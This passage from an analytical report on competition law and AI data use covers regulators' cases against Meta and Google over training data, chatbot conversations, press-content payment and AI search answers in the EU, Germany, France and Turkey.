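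*Commission slams Apple and Meta for breaching the Digital Markets Act* (2025), by the digital-rights campaigners EDRi, called the fine low and regretted that the Commission had not ruled on the newer model. Barczentewicz reports in *How will the EU DMA “pay or consent” decision impact Meta’s business?* that the Commission said Meta might still be in breach when it published its reasons. He criticises the Commission's declared willingness to disregard the economic damage that enforcement does to gatekeepers. Meta challenged the decision in the EU's General Court on 4 July 2025 (Case T-435/25), according to Gupta's *Meta's €200M DMA fine over 'pay or consent'*.

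The same month the Commission warned Meta by letter that its model needed further changes, a step towards periodic fines, as Bloomberg's *Meta Faces New EU Tech Antitrust Clash After €200 Million Fine* (2025) reported. In December the Commission announced that Meta had agreed to let EU users choose, from January 2026, between sharing all their data for fully personalised advertising and sharing less for less personalised advertising.

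Under the Commission's reasoning, a gatekeeper that runs a chatbot would have to offer the same assistant to people who refuse the extra data use. A weaker assistant, or one they had to pay for, would not be an equivalent alternative. This requirement would apply only if Article 5(2) covers the data use, and Meta can still argue after the Cologne ruling that training on pooled posts falls outside it.

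In October 2025 the Commission and the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) published draft joint guidelines on how the DMA and the GDPR fit together, separate from the planned guidance on competition law and data protection. The European Commission (2025) took comments until 4 December. It highlighted consent under Article 5(2), app distribution, moving data between services, access to data, and messaging between different apps, but not AI training. The EDPB's *109th Plenary meeting* mentions further joint guidelines on the AI Act and data-protection law, which seem a likelier place for the subject. In March 2026 the European Commission (2026) said it expected to adopt the final DMA text in the last quarter of the year, and a spokesperson repeated that timetable in May, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission to publish guidelines on relationship between DMA and GDPR* (2026).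 Until final guidelines or a court ruling settle the question, gatekeepers have no official answer on whether a shared training dataset counts as combining.

### Google's commitments in Germany

Germany had meanwhile written its own version of the rule in Section 19a of its competition act, in force since January 2021. It lets the Bundeskartellamt designate a company as having "paramount significance for competition across markets" and then prohibit specific practices, such as making the use of a service conditional on agreeing to the combination of data from other services, without giving users sufficient choice. The company must justify the practice to continue it. The authority designated Google at the end of 2021.

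In January 2023 the Bundeskartellamt sent Google its preliminary objections. Its president, Andreas Mundt, said that data from many services gave Google a strategic advantage and that users needed sufficient choice over how Google processed their data. The authority thought the existing options were too general and not transparent enough. For example, a user who wanted to keep Maps data separate from YouTube might have found only a broad setting that covered both.

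On 5 October 2023 the Bundeskartellamt accepted commitments from Google and closed a proceeding it had opened in May 2021. The Bundeskartellamt's *Proceedings against Alphabet/Google* says the commitments give users better control when Google combines personal data from one of its services with data from its other services or from other companies. Deceptive Patterns' *Bundeskartellamt's Administrative Proceeding against Google* adds that consent must be free, specific, informed and unambiguous, and that Google must present the choices transparently. The commitments apply to more than 25 services that the DMA obligations do not already cover, including Gmail, Google News and the voice assistant. Wolters Kluwer's *The Appropriation of Article 5(2) DMA* therefore considers the case alongside that article.

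The authority reached this result without a finding of abuse and in under two and a half years, compared with more than eight and a half for Facebook. But Google made the commitments before it built its Gemini models into most of its products. The commitments' central term is again "combining". If a German court interpreted that word as the Cologne court did, Google could pool data from several services for training without offering users the choice, provided it did not link the data by user.

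### What developers do with conversations

Unlike public posts, conversations with a chatbot are usually private, and people often include things they would not post. The table gives the main developers' terms for adult consumers at the end of 2025. Companies often revise these terms.

| Developer | Training on consumer chats by default | How to refuse | How long the company keeps chats | Business customers |
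|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Yes, including paid personal plans | A switch in the settings | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days, with legal exceptions | No training by default |
| Anthropic (Claude) | Yes since autumn 2025, through a preselected switch | The same switch, on first notice or later | Up to five years if the user allows training, otherwise 30 days after deletion | No training under commercial terms |
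| Google (Gemini) | Yes, while the app saves the user's activity | Turning off saved activity | 18 months unless changed, and up to three years for chats that human reviewers have seen | No training on Workspace data without permission |
| Meta (Meta AI) | Yes | An objection form in the EU and UK, and no general opt-out elsewhere | No fixed period | Companies could run the Llama models on their own machines |
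| xAI (Grok) | Yes | A switch in the settings | Until the user deletes them, then usually up to 30 days | No training without permission |

Until August 2025 Anthropic was the exception, because it did not generally train on consumers' conversations. On 28 August it announced that users of its free and paid personal plans would have to decide whether it could use their new and resumed chats and coding sessions for training. Existing users saw a notice with a large "Accept" button and a smaller switch for training, already set to "on". To keep using Claude, they had to choose by 8 October, an extended deadline. They could refuse and keep the same service. Anyone who clicked "Accept" without noticing the switch agreed to the training and to having their data kept for up to five years.

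Meta's use of conversations for advertising most closely resembles the conduct in the Facebook case. On 1 October 2025, Meta announced that from 16 December it would use what people said to Meta AI to personalise the posts and advertisements they see. A user who asks the assistant about hiking may then see recommendations for hiking groups and advertisements for boots. Meta said it would not use conversations about subjects such as health, religion or politics for advertising. Users could not opt out, but the change did not initially apply in the EU, the UK or South Korea. Chats with Meta AI in WhatsApp affect what users see in other Meta apps only if they have linked the accounts.

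Meta announced further terms in 2026 that extend its use of people's data for AI. That October, *If You're In the UK or EU, Here's How to Object* (Cole, 2026) reported that people in the EU and the UK could object to certain uses "for now".

### What a user loses by refusing

Under the test for unfair terms, an authority first asks whether the firm imposed the term, which depends on what happens to users who refuse it. German Facebook users who refused in 2019 lost their accounts, and Indian WhatsApp users who refused in January 2021 stood to lose the app. Under the terms at the end of 2025, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok users who turned off training kept their accounts, access to the models and their chat history. An authority would find it hard to call that coercion, however few people change the setting. It could still object to the default or the design of the notice, but those are mainly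 matters for consumer and data-protection law.

Gemini users who refused training by turning off saved activity also lost the record of their future conversations, which Google then kept for up to 72 hours. OpenAI offers a separate switch for training, so the two need not be linked. Someone who uses the assistant for a long project might well accept training to keep their notes. Losing that record is minor compared with losing a social network, but the Federal Court of Justice objected to this kind of bundling in the Facebook case.

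Meta's European users could object to AI training and keep their accounts, but an objection covers only future training and does not stop other people from supplying material about them. Users who made their posts private instead lost their public audience, which the Cologne court recognised some would find unacceptable. Outside Europe, people who did not want Meta to use their conversations with its assistant for training or advertising had to stop using it. They kept Facebook and Instagram and could use a competing chatbot. The harm is therefore less than exclusion from the network, unless Meta builds the assistant so deeply into its apps that people can't use them without it.

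The terms for business customers are evidence on whether developers need consumers' conversations. OpenAI left training on by default for individuals who paid $200 a month for ChatGPT Pro and off by default for companies that paid much less per employee, so it cannot have needed those subscribers' conversations to finance the service. Part of the difference reflects demand from companies, which have trade secrets to protect. But such demand affects the terms only when customers can negotiate or credibly threaten to leave, and an individual subscriber to a standard plan can only cancel.

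## French orders on press content used by Google and Meta

French publishers, despite having lawyers and trade associations, have found it almost as hard as individual chatbot users to bargain with the companies that use their material. France gave publishers a right to payment in 2019. When Google, and later Meta, would not agree on terms, publishers complained to the Autorité de la concurrence, the French competition authority, which treated the failed negotiations as a likely abuse of dominance. The authority has since fined Google €750 million, partly because of how Google trained an AI model on press articles.

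### A right to payment without a price

The law of 24 July 2019 implemented Article 15 of an EU copyright directive. It gives publishers and news agencies related rights, which resemble copyright but last only two years. An online platform needs their permission to reproduce an article, photograph or video, even in part. Plain hyperlinks and very short extracts are exempt, unless an extract tells readers enough that they no longer need the article.

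According to the Autorité de la concurrence's *Décision n° 26-MC-01 du 8 juillet 2026* (2026), the payment a platform owes publishers for press content depends on what it earns from that content, directly or indirectly. Failing that, the parties can agree on a lump sum. The parties must also consider what publishers invest, how much they contribute to political and general news, and how heavily the platform uses their work. The platform alone has most of the relevant figures, so it must give publishers all the information they need to assess the payment.

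Parliament wanted publishers to receive some of the advertising money that had moved to the platforms. Press advertising revenue fell from €3.1 billion in 2012 to €1.6 billion in 2025, according to a Senate report cited in Journal du Net's *Le Parlement adopte définitivement une loi sur les droits voisins* (2026). But Parliament set no tariff and appointed nobody to set one, so publishers could earn only what they negotiated.

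### Google's offer of nothing

In September 2019, a month before the law took effect, Google announced that it would stop showing extracts and images from French press sites unless the publishers let it do so for free. Most publishers agreed. A bare headline attracts fewer clicks, and search engines supplied between 26% and 90% of the traffic that 32 French titles received from other sites. Google handled about nine in ten French searches.

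The law allowed publishers to grant free licences, so Google could argue that it was complying. Publishers' groups and the news agency Agence France-Presse complained to the Autorité that November, and on 9 April 2020 it ordered interim measures, binding orders that an authority makes before its investigation ends. It had to show only that Google's conduct was likely to be an abuse and was causing serious and immediate harm. It identified three likely abuses:

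- **Unfair terms.** Publishers had no real alternative to accepting, so it was rational for them to give away content from which Google profited.
- **Discrimination.** Google offered every publisher the same price, zero, without considering how their situations differed.
- **Getting round the law.** Google used the option of a free licence to make non-payment the general rule, and it withheld the information that publishers needed to negotiate.

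Publishers accepted Google's terms because Google was dominant. They could have refused a small website permission to use their extracts and lost little, but if they had refused Google they would have lost readers. Their new right therefore gave them very little bargaining power with the company whose payment mattered most.

The Autorité ordered Google to negotiate in good faith within three months of a publisher's request. The talks had to cover Google's use of the publisher's content since October 2019 and were not allowed to affect how Google indexed, ranked or displayed the publisher's articles. The Paris Court of Appeal upheld the measures on 8 October 2020.

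### The fines and the commitments

On 12 July 2021 the Autorité fined Google €500 million for disobeying these orders. Google had tried to make publishers negotiate over Showcase, its new news-licensing programme, instead of the articles it already displayed. The information it supplied was also late and incomplete. The Autorité threatened further penalties of up to €900,000 a day if Google did not make publishers a proper offer.

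On 21 June 2022 the Autorité accepted commitments from Google and closed the main case. Google promised to supply data, to make a payment offer within three months, and to accept arbitration if the talks failed. An independent trustee would monitor Google's conduct for five years, a term the Autorité could extend once. Google also dropped its appeal against the fine.

On 15 March 2024 the Autorité fined Google another €250 million, which A&O Shearman's *EU leads global charge as abuse of dominance cases target Big Tech* (2025) says was for failing to keep its 2022 commitments. The Autorité found that Google had broken four of the seven commitments. For example, Google had set a threshold below which it paid publishers nothing, so the smallest publishers were still unpaid, as in 2019.

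### What the Autorité found about Bard

The 2024 decision also dealt with Bard, the chatbot that Google launched in the EU in July 2023 and later renamed Gemini. Google had trained the model behind Bard on content from publishers and news agencies without telling them or the Autorité. Publishers therefore negotiated payment without knowing about a new and potentially valuable use of their work.

Until 28 September 2023, publishers could not keep their articles out of Bard without blocking Google altogether, which also removed the articles from its search results and Google News. On that date, Google introduced Google-Extended, an instruction that a site can add to its robots.txt file to refuse only the use of its articles for AI. The Autorité found that Google had linked the AI use to the display of articles in its other services, which made it harder for publishers to negotiate payment.

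Google had put publishers in a similar position in 2019, when they had to let it show extracts of their articles for free or lose readers. The new instruction came after Google had already trained the model on some of their articles, so it could not prevent that use.

The Bard finding comes closest of any French decision to addressing the training data of a frontier AI developer, but it is a finding that Google broke its commitments. The Autorité therefore did not have to define a market that included chatbots, show that Google dominated it, or prove that training on the articles was unfair. It expressly left open whether related rights cover the training of an AI model, so it did not decide that Google owed publishers anything for that training. Google agreed not to contest the facts in return for a settlement, and no court has reviewed them.

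None of the other Google decisions established an abuse either. The 2020 decision found one likely, the 2021 decision fined Google for disobeying orders, and the 2022 decision accepted commitments and closed the case without a finding. An authority that wanted to challenge another developer for doing what Google did with Bard would have to prove dominance and unfairness from the beginning. The Autorité may have to do the same if it acts on the complaints that French publishers made in 2026 about AI Overviews, Google's AI-written answers above its search results.

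### Meta's dominance and its payment formula

Meta had signed agreements with the Alliance de la presse d'information générale (APIG), which represents more than 300 newspapers, and the Société des droits voisins de la presse (DVP), which manages related rights for publishers and agencies. According to the Autorité de la concurrence's *Related rights* (2026), Meta stopped paying when the agreements expired, at the end of 2024 for the DVP and a month later for the APIG. It kept showing their members' content, and both bodies complained in 2025. On 8 July 2026 the Autorité ordered interim measures in each case.

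Meta argued that the relevant market was the online distribution of news, in which it plays a small part. The Autorité de la concurrence replied that the relevant market was the one in which Meta shows the content and from which it should pay publishers. It defined that market as personal social networks across the European Economic Area, including hybrids such as Instagram, Snapchat and TikTok, adopting the European Commission's 2024 definition from a case about Facebook Marketplace.

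Facebook and Instagram had a combined share of 65% to 75% in each year from 2022 to 2024, whether the Autorité counted daily or monthly users. TikTok and Snapchat were far behind. These shares count people twice if they use both Facebook and Instagram, but the Autorité thought that people use several networks partly because each serves a different purpose, which can strengthen the largest one. The finding of dominance is provisional, since interim measures require only that dominance is likely.

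The dispute was mainly about how Meta calculated its first offer to the APIG:

1. For two weeks in late 2024, Meta showed some French Facebook users plain blue links to news articles instead of "rich" links with a picture and an extract. It measured how much less they used Facebook.
2. It multiplied the percentage drop by Facebook's French revenue.
3. It kept only the part that it attributed to links posted by ordinary users. In Meta's view, publishers who post their own articles accept its terms of service, which include a free licence.
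4. It kept only the share belonging to the APIG's members.
5. It multiplied the result by what it called a "good-faith adjustment", and added a premium for titles that cover political and general news.

The real figures are confidential, but invented ones show how each step reduces the sum. If Facebook earned €1 billion in France and people would use it 1% less without rich links, those links would be worth €10 million. If users posted 40% of the links and the APIG's members accounted for half of those, €2 million would remain before the adjustments.

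Meta's offer was 70% to 80% lower than the total it had paid under the previous agreement. Most of that money had been for Facebook News, a separate tab that Meta closed in France in December 2023, so a lower total was to be expected. But the offer was also about half of what Meta had paid for its other existing services alone. In its last two offers, Meta abandoned the formula and started from the old payment for those services, without explaining why.

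Meta defended the formula as a fair measure of what news adds to its platforms. Paying for added value is reasonable, but the test measured only the difference between rich and plain links, rather than between Facebook with and without news. It also lasted two weeks, which may be too short for people to change their habits.

### How missing figures became an unfair condition

The Autorité objected that publishers could not check the formula, and did not have to decide whether it produced the wrong price. The APIG could reproduce Meta's final arithmetic but could not see how Meta had chosen the users in the test or why it had picked those multipliers.

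The APIG waited more than nine months for Meta to disclose its French revenues from Facebook, Instagram and Threads, and then received only ranges. Meta's staff read figures aloud at a meeting in February 2025, but the slides Meta sent afterwards had those figures blacked out. When the Autorité heard the case in April 2026, Meta still had not said how often people saw or clicked on the publishers' content.

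To find the terms unfair, the Autorité had to show that Meta had imposed them, which was not obvious because the APIG had turned down four offers. The Autorité pointed out that Meta alone had designed the test and the methods, and that publishers had to accept its standard terms of service to use Facebook. A stronger reason to consider the terms imposed is that Meta kept the content and stopped paying after the APIG refused, whereas a buyer that fails to agree a price normally has to do without the goods.

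The Autorité called the terms unfair after comparing them with the purpose of the 2019 law. Parliament had chosen negotiation as the way to share the platforms' gains, and publishers could not negotiate without the figures. The Autorité relied on its earlier decisions that treated terms as potentially unfair if they were ambiguous or hard to understand. It also cited its finding against Google that partial and late information stops publishers from linking the use of their content to the platform's revenue and the payment offered.

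Suppose a law requires a platform to pay publishers a fair share of what it earns from their content. The platform offers them a fixed annual sum, refuses to show them its accounts, and uses the content whether they agree or not. An authority can object to the refusal without working out what the content is worth. To apply the *United Brands* price test, however, the Autorité would have needed the figures that Meta was withholding.

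The Autorité also found that Meta had probably got round the law by withholding information and by leaving out most of the content for which publishers could claim payment. Meta excluded Instagram and WhatsApp, everything that publishers posted themselves, and their photos and videos, which the law expressly covers. The Autorité followed the Commission's decision against Apple in holding that it did not have to prove that dominance had caused the terms.

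Meta's best argument was that publishers hardly depend on it. It said that social networks' share of traffic to publishers' sites had fallen between January 2023 and June 2025, while Google's had risen from 56% to 70%. The Autorité answered that publishers who receive few visitors from Facebook need the payment all the more, because Meta designs its services to keep people inside them and publishers cannot earn advertising revenue from the readers they lose to it. That is a good reason for the law to require payment, but a weaker reason to think that Meta can coerce publishers, who would lose far less by leaving Facebook than by leaving Google.

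Meta also called the dispute an ordinary commercial disagreement. The Autorité replied that the 2019 law imposes transparency duties on Meta that ordinary buyers do not have. Without that law, Meta's description would have been hard to refute.

### What Meta has to do

The orders in the APIG's case apply until the Autorité decides whether Meta actually committed an abuse:

| Order | What it requires | Timing |
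|---|---|---|
| Negotiate | Good-faith talks about all Meta services that reuse protected content, using transparent, objective and non-discriminatory criteria | No deadline for an agreement, which must cover use since 1 February 2025 |
| Disclose | Revenue for each network, 24 months of data on how people used the publishers' content, comparable data for all content, and the rules for displaying it | 15 days, and 15 days for each further request |
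| Preserve display | No worsening of how Meta displays the publishers' content, though it may still improve its services | As long as the talks last |
| Report | Regular accounts of how Meta is complying | First report within four weeks, then monthly |

The Autorité de la concurrence (2026) handled the DVP's complaint in a parallel decision, 26-MC-02, and ordered similar measures.

The APIG had also asked the Autorité to make Meta keep paying at the old rate during the talks and reach an agreement within three months. Publishers would have been paid sooner under these measures, but the Autorité refused both. It said that it could not set a price for the parties, even provisionally, and had no legal means of forcing them to agree. The main weakness of the remedy is that Meta can comply with every order and still offer an amount that publishers reject.

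### The appeal and the new law

Meta appealed against both decisions on 6 August 2026. On 29 October the Paris Court of Appeal rejected the appeals and upheld the measures in full, according to Digital Policy Alert. Gide (2026), the law firm that represented the DVP, reports that the court considered that competition law applies even though a special law already governs these payments. The firm adds that the court thought Meta's opaque methods could produce payments largely unrelated to its use of the content. The judges said only that Meta's practices might be an abuse, since the main investigation continues. Meta told Reuters that it was assessing its next steps and would keep complying and negotiating (*Meta loses appeals against interim measures imposed by French regulators*, 2026).

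Parliament has meanwhile dealt with the problem that the Autorité could not, by adopting a law on 19 November 2026 that lets Arcom, the French media regulator, demand data from platforms, penalise them and set the payment itself (Boero, 2026, *Droits voisins*). The Senate's June version gave platforms 30 days to supply information and allowed fines of up to 1% of turnover (Blocman, 2026, *Related rights for newspaper publishers*). The law appeared in the official journal on 27 November (Satellifacts, 2026, *PPL Droits voisins*). The Autorité had reserved the right to lift its orders early if Parliament changed the rules on related rights, so Arcom may now take over much of the dispute.

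### How far the French approach reaches

Other EU countries could follow France, because Article 15 applies to all of them. On 12 May 2026 the EU Court of Justice ruled on an Italian scheme that requires platforms to negotiate with publishers, share data and not reduce publishers' visibility during the talks. In *Droits voisins* (2026), APIG welcomed the judgment as confirming that Article 15 covers every online service provider and that member states may regulate how the parties arrive at fair payment. The Court reasoned that only the platforms have the information needed to value their use of the press, which is also the basis of the French case against Meta.

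It is less certain that this applies to AI, even for newspapers. The order to Meta covers all of its services that reuse protected content. The Autorité de la concurrence lists the Meta AI chatbot among the company's news-related services and notes that Meta has paid to use news from Reuters, Le Monde and Le Figaro in it. If the chatbot reproduces extracts from APIG members' publications, the order probably covers those extracts.

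Training is different because the model may never display the article. The same EU directive lets companies copy lawfully accessible material for automated analysis unless the owner has opted out. If that exception covers training, a publisher that has not opted out can't claim payment for that use. In April 2025, a Hungarian court asked the EU Court of Justice how Article 15 applies to a chatbot (*Like Company*, Case C-250/25). In July 2026, the Autorité cited the case as still pending.

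No equivalent law covers most other training data. No statute requires a developer to pay forum users for their posts or chatbot users for their conversations, or to tell them what it earned from either. An authority could still ask whether a dominant developer needed the material and whether people could refuse to provide it, but it could not treat secrecy about the material's value as contrary to a statute.

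Where a law requires payment, publishers may not need to prove dominance. In September 2025 the Paris Court of Appeal held, in a case involving X, that a platform may break the 2019 related-rights law if it systematically reuses press content relying only on its terms of service. That law binds platforms of any size. Competition law led to interim orders, large fines and protection for publishers against being demoted in search results while they negotiated, but the 2019 law established that they were owed payment.

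## The EU and Turkish investigations of Google's AI search

French publishers could challenge Google's free use of their extracts because Parliament had given them a right to payment. No law is as clear about the answers Google's AI now writes from the same articles. The European Commission opened a case about those answers under Article 102 on 9 December 2025, and Turkey's competition authority followed in 2026. The EU Court of Justice is considering whether a chatbot can infringe a publisher's rights by answering from its articles. In all of these proceedings, much depends on whether a publisher can realistically refuse Google.

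### One crawler for links and answers

AI Overviews are summaries, written by Google's Gemini model, that appear above the ordinary search results and link to some of the pages they draw on. AI Mode is a separate tab that works like a chatbot. It splits a question into several searches and combines the results into one answer. In May 2026 Google merged the two into a single AI search experience. Both use grounding, and a publisher's page passes through these steps:

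1. Google's crawler fetches the page, and Google stores a copy in its search index.
2. When someone searches, Google picks relevant pages from the index.
3. Google lists links to those pages, as search engines always have.
4. Google also gives text from some of them to Gemini, which writes the answer at the top.

Google uses one crawler to fetch pages for both its search links and its AI answers, and a site's robots.txt file controls only the fetching. A publisher that blocked the crawler to keep its articles out of the answers therefore also dropped out of search. The Google-Extended instruction of 2023 did not help, because Google treated the AI answers as part of search. A publisher could also forbid Google to show extracts from its pages, but its ordinary links then lost their extracts too and got fewer clicks.

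The Next Web's *UK forces Google to let publishers opt out of AI search results* described this as a binary choice between supplying content for the summaries and disappearing from search. In the ferry example, the equivalent would be an operator that carries an island baker's bread to the mainland only if she hands over her recipe, and then sells the same bread on board.

### The Commission's two-part case

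One part of the case concerns web pages. According to the European Commission's *Commission opens investigation into possible anticompetitive conduct by Google*, Google may have used publishers' content for its AI answers without appropriate compensation, and without giving them a way to refuse without losing their place in search. The Commission noted that many publishers depend on Google for readers and do not want to risk losing them.

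The other part concerns YouTube, which Google owns. Anyone who uploads a video must let Google use it for various purposes, including training generative AI models. The Commission says that Google does not pay creators for their content. This presumably refers to the use of videos for training, since YouTube shares advertising revenue with many creators. YouTube's policies also forbid rival developers from training their models on these videos.

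The Commission is examining whether Google imposes unfair terms on publishers and creators, which would be exploitative abuse. It is also examining whether Google gives itself privileged access to their content at the expense of rival AI developers, which would be exclusionary abuse. Both charges could apply to web pages and to videos, so the Commission has four possible claims:

| Claim | What the Commission has to prove |
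|---|---|
| Google exploits publishers | Google dominates general search. Publishers cannot effectively refuse the AI use, which harms them. Google does not need to tie it to search. |
| Google uses web pages to shut out AI rivals | Dominance in search gives Google pages that rivals cannot get on similar terms, and this advantage can weaken them. |
| Google exploits YouTube creators | YouTube dominates a market for sharing videos. Creators must accept the training licence, which harms them. YouTube does not need it to host their videos. |
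| Google uses YouTube videos to shut out AI rivals | YouTube is dominant. Rivals have no adequate substitute for the videos, the ban can weaken them, and Google has no good justification for it. |

Dominance in search should be easy to prove. The Commission found Google dominant in general search in its 2017 decision on comparison shopping, which the Court of Justice upheld in 2024. The Commission has no comparable decision on YouTube, and Google could argue that creators can also post on TikTok or Instagram. The Commission would probably answer that creators cannot take their subscribers with them. The Bundeskartellamt made a similar point about Facebook users and their friends.

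The test for unfair terms suits the YouTube claim well. In *BRT v SABAM* the Court objected to a copyright society that took more rights from its members than it needed, and YouTube can host videos without training a model on them. The claim about web pages is harder to make. Google has no contract with many of the publishers whose pages it uses, so the "term" is whatever they lose by refusing that use. Google can also argue that an AI answer is now a form of search result, and that a site can't expect to choose which parts of a search engine it appears in.

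The Commission's phrase "appropriate compensation" raises the problem of pricing again. If the Commission finds that Google pays publishers too little, it has to say what their content is worth, perhaps by comparing licences that AI developers have bought. It could avoid this by objecting only that publishers cannot refuse the use of their content, and leaving the price to negotiation. The French authority did this with Meta, but it was able to rely on a statute that requires platforms to disclose their figures.

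A newspaper can block OpenAI's crawler without losing its place in Google's results, so it can demand payment from OpenAI, while Google gets the same articles for free. To prove exclusion, the Commission has to show that this difference affects competition in AI. Google can reply that OpenAI and Anthropic built leading models without owning a search engine or a video site. It may also cite *Bronner* (1998), in which the Court of Justice held that a dominant firm need not share its own facilities with competitors unless they are indispensable. Google would find it harder to defend its ban on rivals' use of YouTube videos as protection of its own property, because the videos belong to the people who made them.

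A remedy for the exclusion of Google's rivals could worsen the exploitation of creators. If the Commission required Google to give every AI developer access to YouTube's videos, rivals would benefit, but creators who object to AI training on their videos would be worse off unless they could refuse or were paid.

The law firm Loyens & Loeff's *Formal investigation and alleged anti-competitive practices* describes the case as a fact-finding investigation in which no allegations have been proven. The Commission has no legal deadline for concluding it. The Commission has also fined Google €460 million under the Digital Markets Act over nine services in search. That decision makes no finding on AI Overviews, according to Rijo's *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision* (2026).

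### Google's defence and the June opt-out

Google responded in December 2025 that the case risked stifling innovation in a market that was more competitive than ever. This argument is stronger against the exclusion claims than against the exploitation claims. Competition among chatbots limits Google's power over their users, but it does little for publishers that depend on search engines for readers, because Google has few sizeable rivals in search.

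Google's other main answer is that publishers can now opt out of its AI features. In June 2026, on the day the UK's competition authority ordered it to offer such a choice, Google announced controls that let a site stay in ordinary search results while keeping its content out of the AI features. It said it would offer them worldwide. PPC Land reported that a senior Google executive had told a London conference that February that building the controls was a "huge engineering project". Google announced them within four months, so it would struggle to argue that search could not work without tying inclusion in search results to use in AI features. The work of separating the two may still explain part of the delay.

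Publishers doubt that the controls are usable. In Digiday's *Google’s AI opt-out leaves publishers with a choice they can’t safely use*, Chris Dicker of Candr Media Group complains that Google groups AI Overviews and AI Mode together, so a site cannot accept one and refuse the other. Dicker also fears that Google could add Discover, its feed of recommended articles, to the same control. Many publishers get so much traffic from Discover that they could not then opt out.

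In July 2026 the Commission sent publishers a questionnaire, with answers due by 28 August. *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google’s AI opt-out is any use* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that it asked whether they planned to opt out, what would persuade them to, and what they thought of Google's merger of the two AI features. *EU antitrust regulators Quiz Publishers on Google's AI search opt-out* (The News International, 2026) adds that it asked about commercial factors. The Commission seems to doubt that offering an opt-out is enough. A site that opts out loses its place at the top of the page, where people look first, and an AI answer that draws away its readers may still appear there.

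Before June 2026, Google offered sites no opt-out that left their search results unaffected. Even if Google now had a good opt-out, the Commission could still treat that period as an abuse and fine Google for it.

### What AI answers do to publishers' traffic

The Commission also has to show that the AI answers harm publishers, and the usual evidence is lost traffic. The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 adults in the United States during March 2025. They clicked an ordinary result 8% of the time when a search produced an AI summary, compared with 15% when it did not. They clicked a link inside the summary only 1% of the time.

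Some of that gap probably comes from differences in the searches themselves. Google tends to show summaries for questions, and someone who asks when a war ended may need only the date, whether or not a summary appears. Pew compared different searches rather than the same search with and without a summary, so its figures cannot show how many clicks the summaries prevented.

Digital Content Next, a trade body for American publishers, instead collected traffic figures from 19 members for eight weeks in May and June 2025. Their traffic from Google search was typically 10% lower than a year earlier. This measure is closer to what the Commission needs to know, but the sample was small and the publishers had an interest in the result.

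The loss at one large publisher was much greater. People Inc., which owns many magazine brands, lost a total of 800 million visits from Google between the first quarters of 2024 and 2026, according to Digiday's report on its earnings. The count is the company's own and does not separate the effect of AI answers from that of other changes, such as Google's ranking updates or readers' move to chatbots.

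Google disputes the evidence, saying that Pew used a flawed method and an unrepresentative set of searches. In August 2025 its head of search, Liz Reid, wrote that total clicks from search to websites had been "relatively stable" over the year, and that more of them came from people who stayed on the page. She blamed reports of large losses on poor methods, isolated examples and falls in traffic that predated the AI features.

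Reid published no figures to support this. She also acknowledged that some sites were losing traffic while others gained, so newspapers could have lost heavily even if the total was stable. The evidence suggests that at least some publishers have lost readers, which may be enough if the Commission applies the threshold of appreciable harm that it used against Apple. The Commission would need far better data to put a price on the content, and Google holds most of that data.

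### Two French complaints

Google launched AI Overviews and AI Mode in France on 22 July 2026, and publishers there complained to two authorities. In August, an association of publishers went to the Autorité de la concurrence, which had just ordered Meta to negotiate with French newspapers. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *French media ask the competition watchdog to make Google pay* that the publishers want a similar order for AI Overviews, requiring Google to resume talks and draw up a plan to pay them. In *Google AI summaries* (2026), Euronews identified the complainants as French dailies.

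In October five other groups complained to the Commission. They represent magazines, the specialist press, independent news sites, online publishers and digital marketing businesses. Rijo (2026), in *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews*, quotes their statement of 29 October, in which they call themselves the largest coalition of French website publishers to come before the EU's competition authority. They object that they depend on Google to reach readers, while Google uses their content for features likely to replace visits to their sites. They promised documentary evidence but have not published the complaint, and the statement contains no traffic figures.

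Once the Commission opens a case, national authorities can no longer apply EU competition law to the same practices, so the Autorité may be unable to treat AI Overviews as an abuse while the Commission's case continues. It could still enforce the commitments on paying for press content that it accepted from Google in 2022, as it did when it fined Google over Bard. It is uncertain whether those commitments cover the new features, but publishers relying on them would not have to prove an abuse.

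### Turkey's interim order

The Turkish Competition Authority has moved faster than the Commission by ordering Google to change its terms while the authority investigates. Its decision-making body, the Competition Board, began a preliminary inquiry on 27 August 2026 and adopted interim measures on 8 October. On 2 November the authority announced the measures and a full investigation into whether the two AI features break Turkey's ban on abuse of dominance.

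According to Rijo (2026), in *Turkey forces Google to let news sites exit AI Overviews*, the preliminary inquiry asked four questions:

1. Have the features changed how people look for information, and has this reduced traffic to news publishers and other content creators?
2. Do Google's agreements with news publishers contain unfair terms on the use of their content?
3. Do the features have exclusionary effects on news publishers, other content creators and AI chatbots?
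4. Has Google treated news publishers differently when selecting or licensing their content as a source for the answers?

The Turkish Board is also asking whether Google shuts out publishers, whereas the Commission's announcement mentions only rival AI developers as possible victims of exclusion. The Board's approach treats a newspaper as Google's competitor for readers' attention as well as its supplier, which makes sense if people read the summary instead of the article. The baker in the ferry example is in the same position, since the operator both takes her recipe and sells bread to her customers.

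While the investigation runs, Google must:

- not discriminate among news publishers;
- reflect the economic value of their content in its terms;
- let them decide whether it may use their content for AI, without that choice affecting their visibility or indexing elsewhere on Google.

The announcement gives no deadline or technical method, so it is unclear whether the opt-out Google introduced in June would satisfy the Board, or whether Google must let publishers accept one AI feature and refuse another. For now, the duties protect only news publishers, although the Board's questions also mention other content creators.

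Paying for "economic value" will probably cause the most trouble. In France, the 2019 law at least lists what the parties have to consider, and the French competition authority ordered platforms to disclose their figures. The EU directive behind that law does not apply in Turkey. Without a formula, Google can estimate the articles' value itself, and the Board would then have to assess that estimate or accept it.

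Turkish law allows interim measures where serious and irreparable harm is likely before a final decision. The Board had already used this power against Meta in the spring, according to the Turkish Competition Authority's *It was Decided to Initiate an Investigation and Impose an Interim Measure* (2026). The Board has also dealt with Google before. The Authority's *Google General Search Investigation Decision Announcement* (2024) concerned a claim that Google used its dominance in search to obstruct other websites, and in December 2024 the Board fined the company 2.6 billion lira over its advertising technology for publishers.

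### The Advocate General's opinion in *Like Company*

The Commission and the Turkish Board are both investigating whether Google abuses its market power. In *Like Company v Google* (Case C-250/25), by contrast, the Court of Justice has to decide what publishers can forbid under copyright law. The case comes from a Hungarian court and is the first on generative AI to reach the Court.

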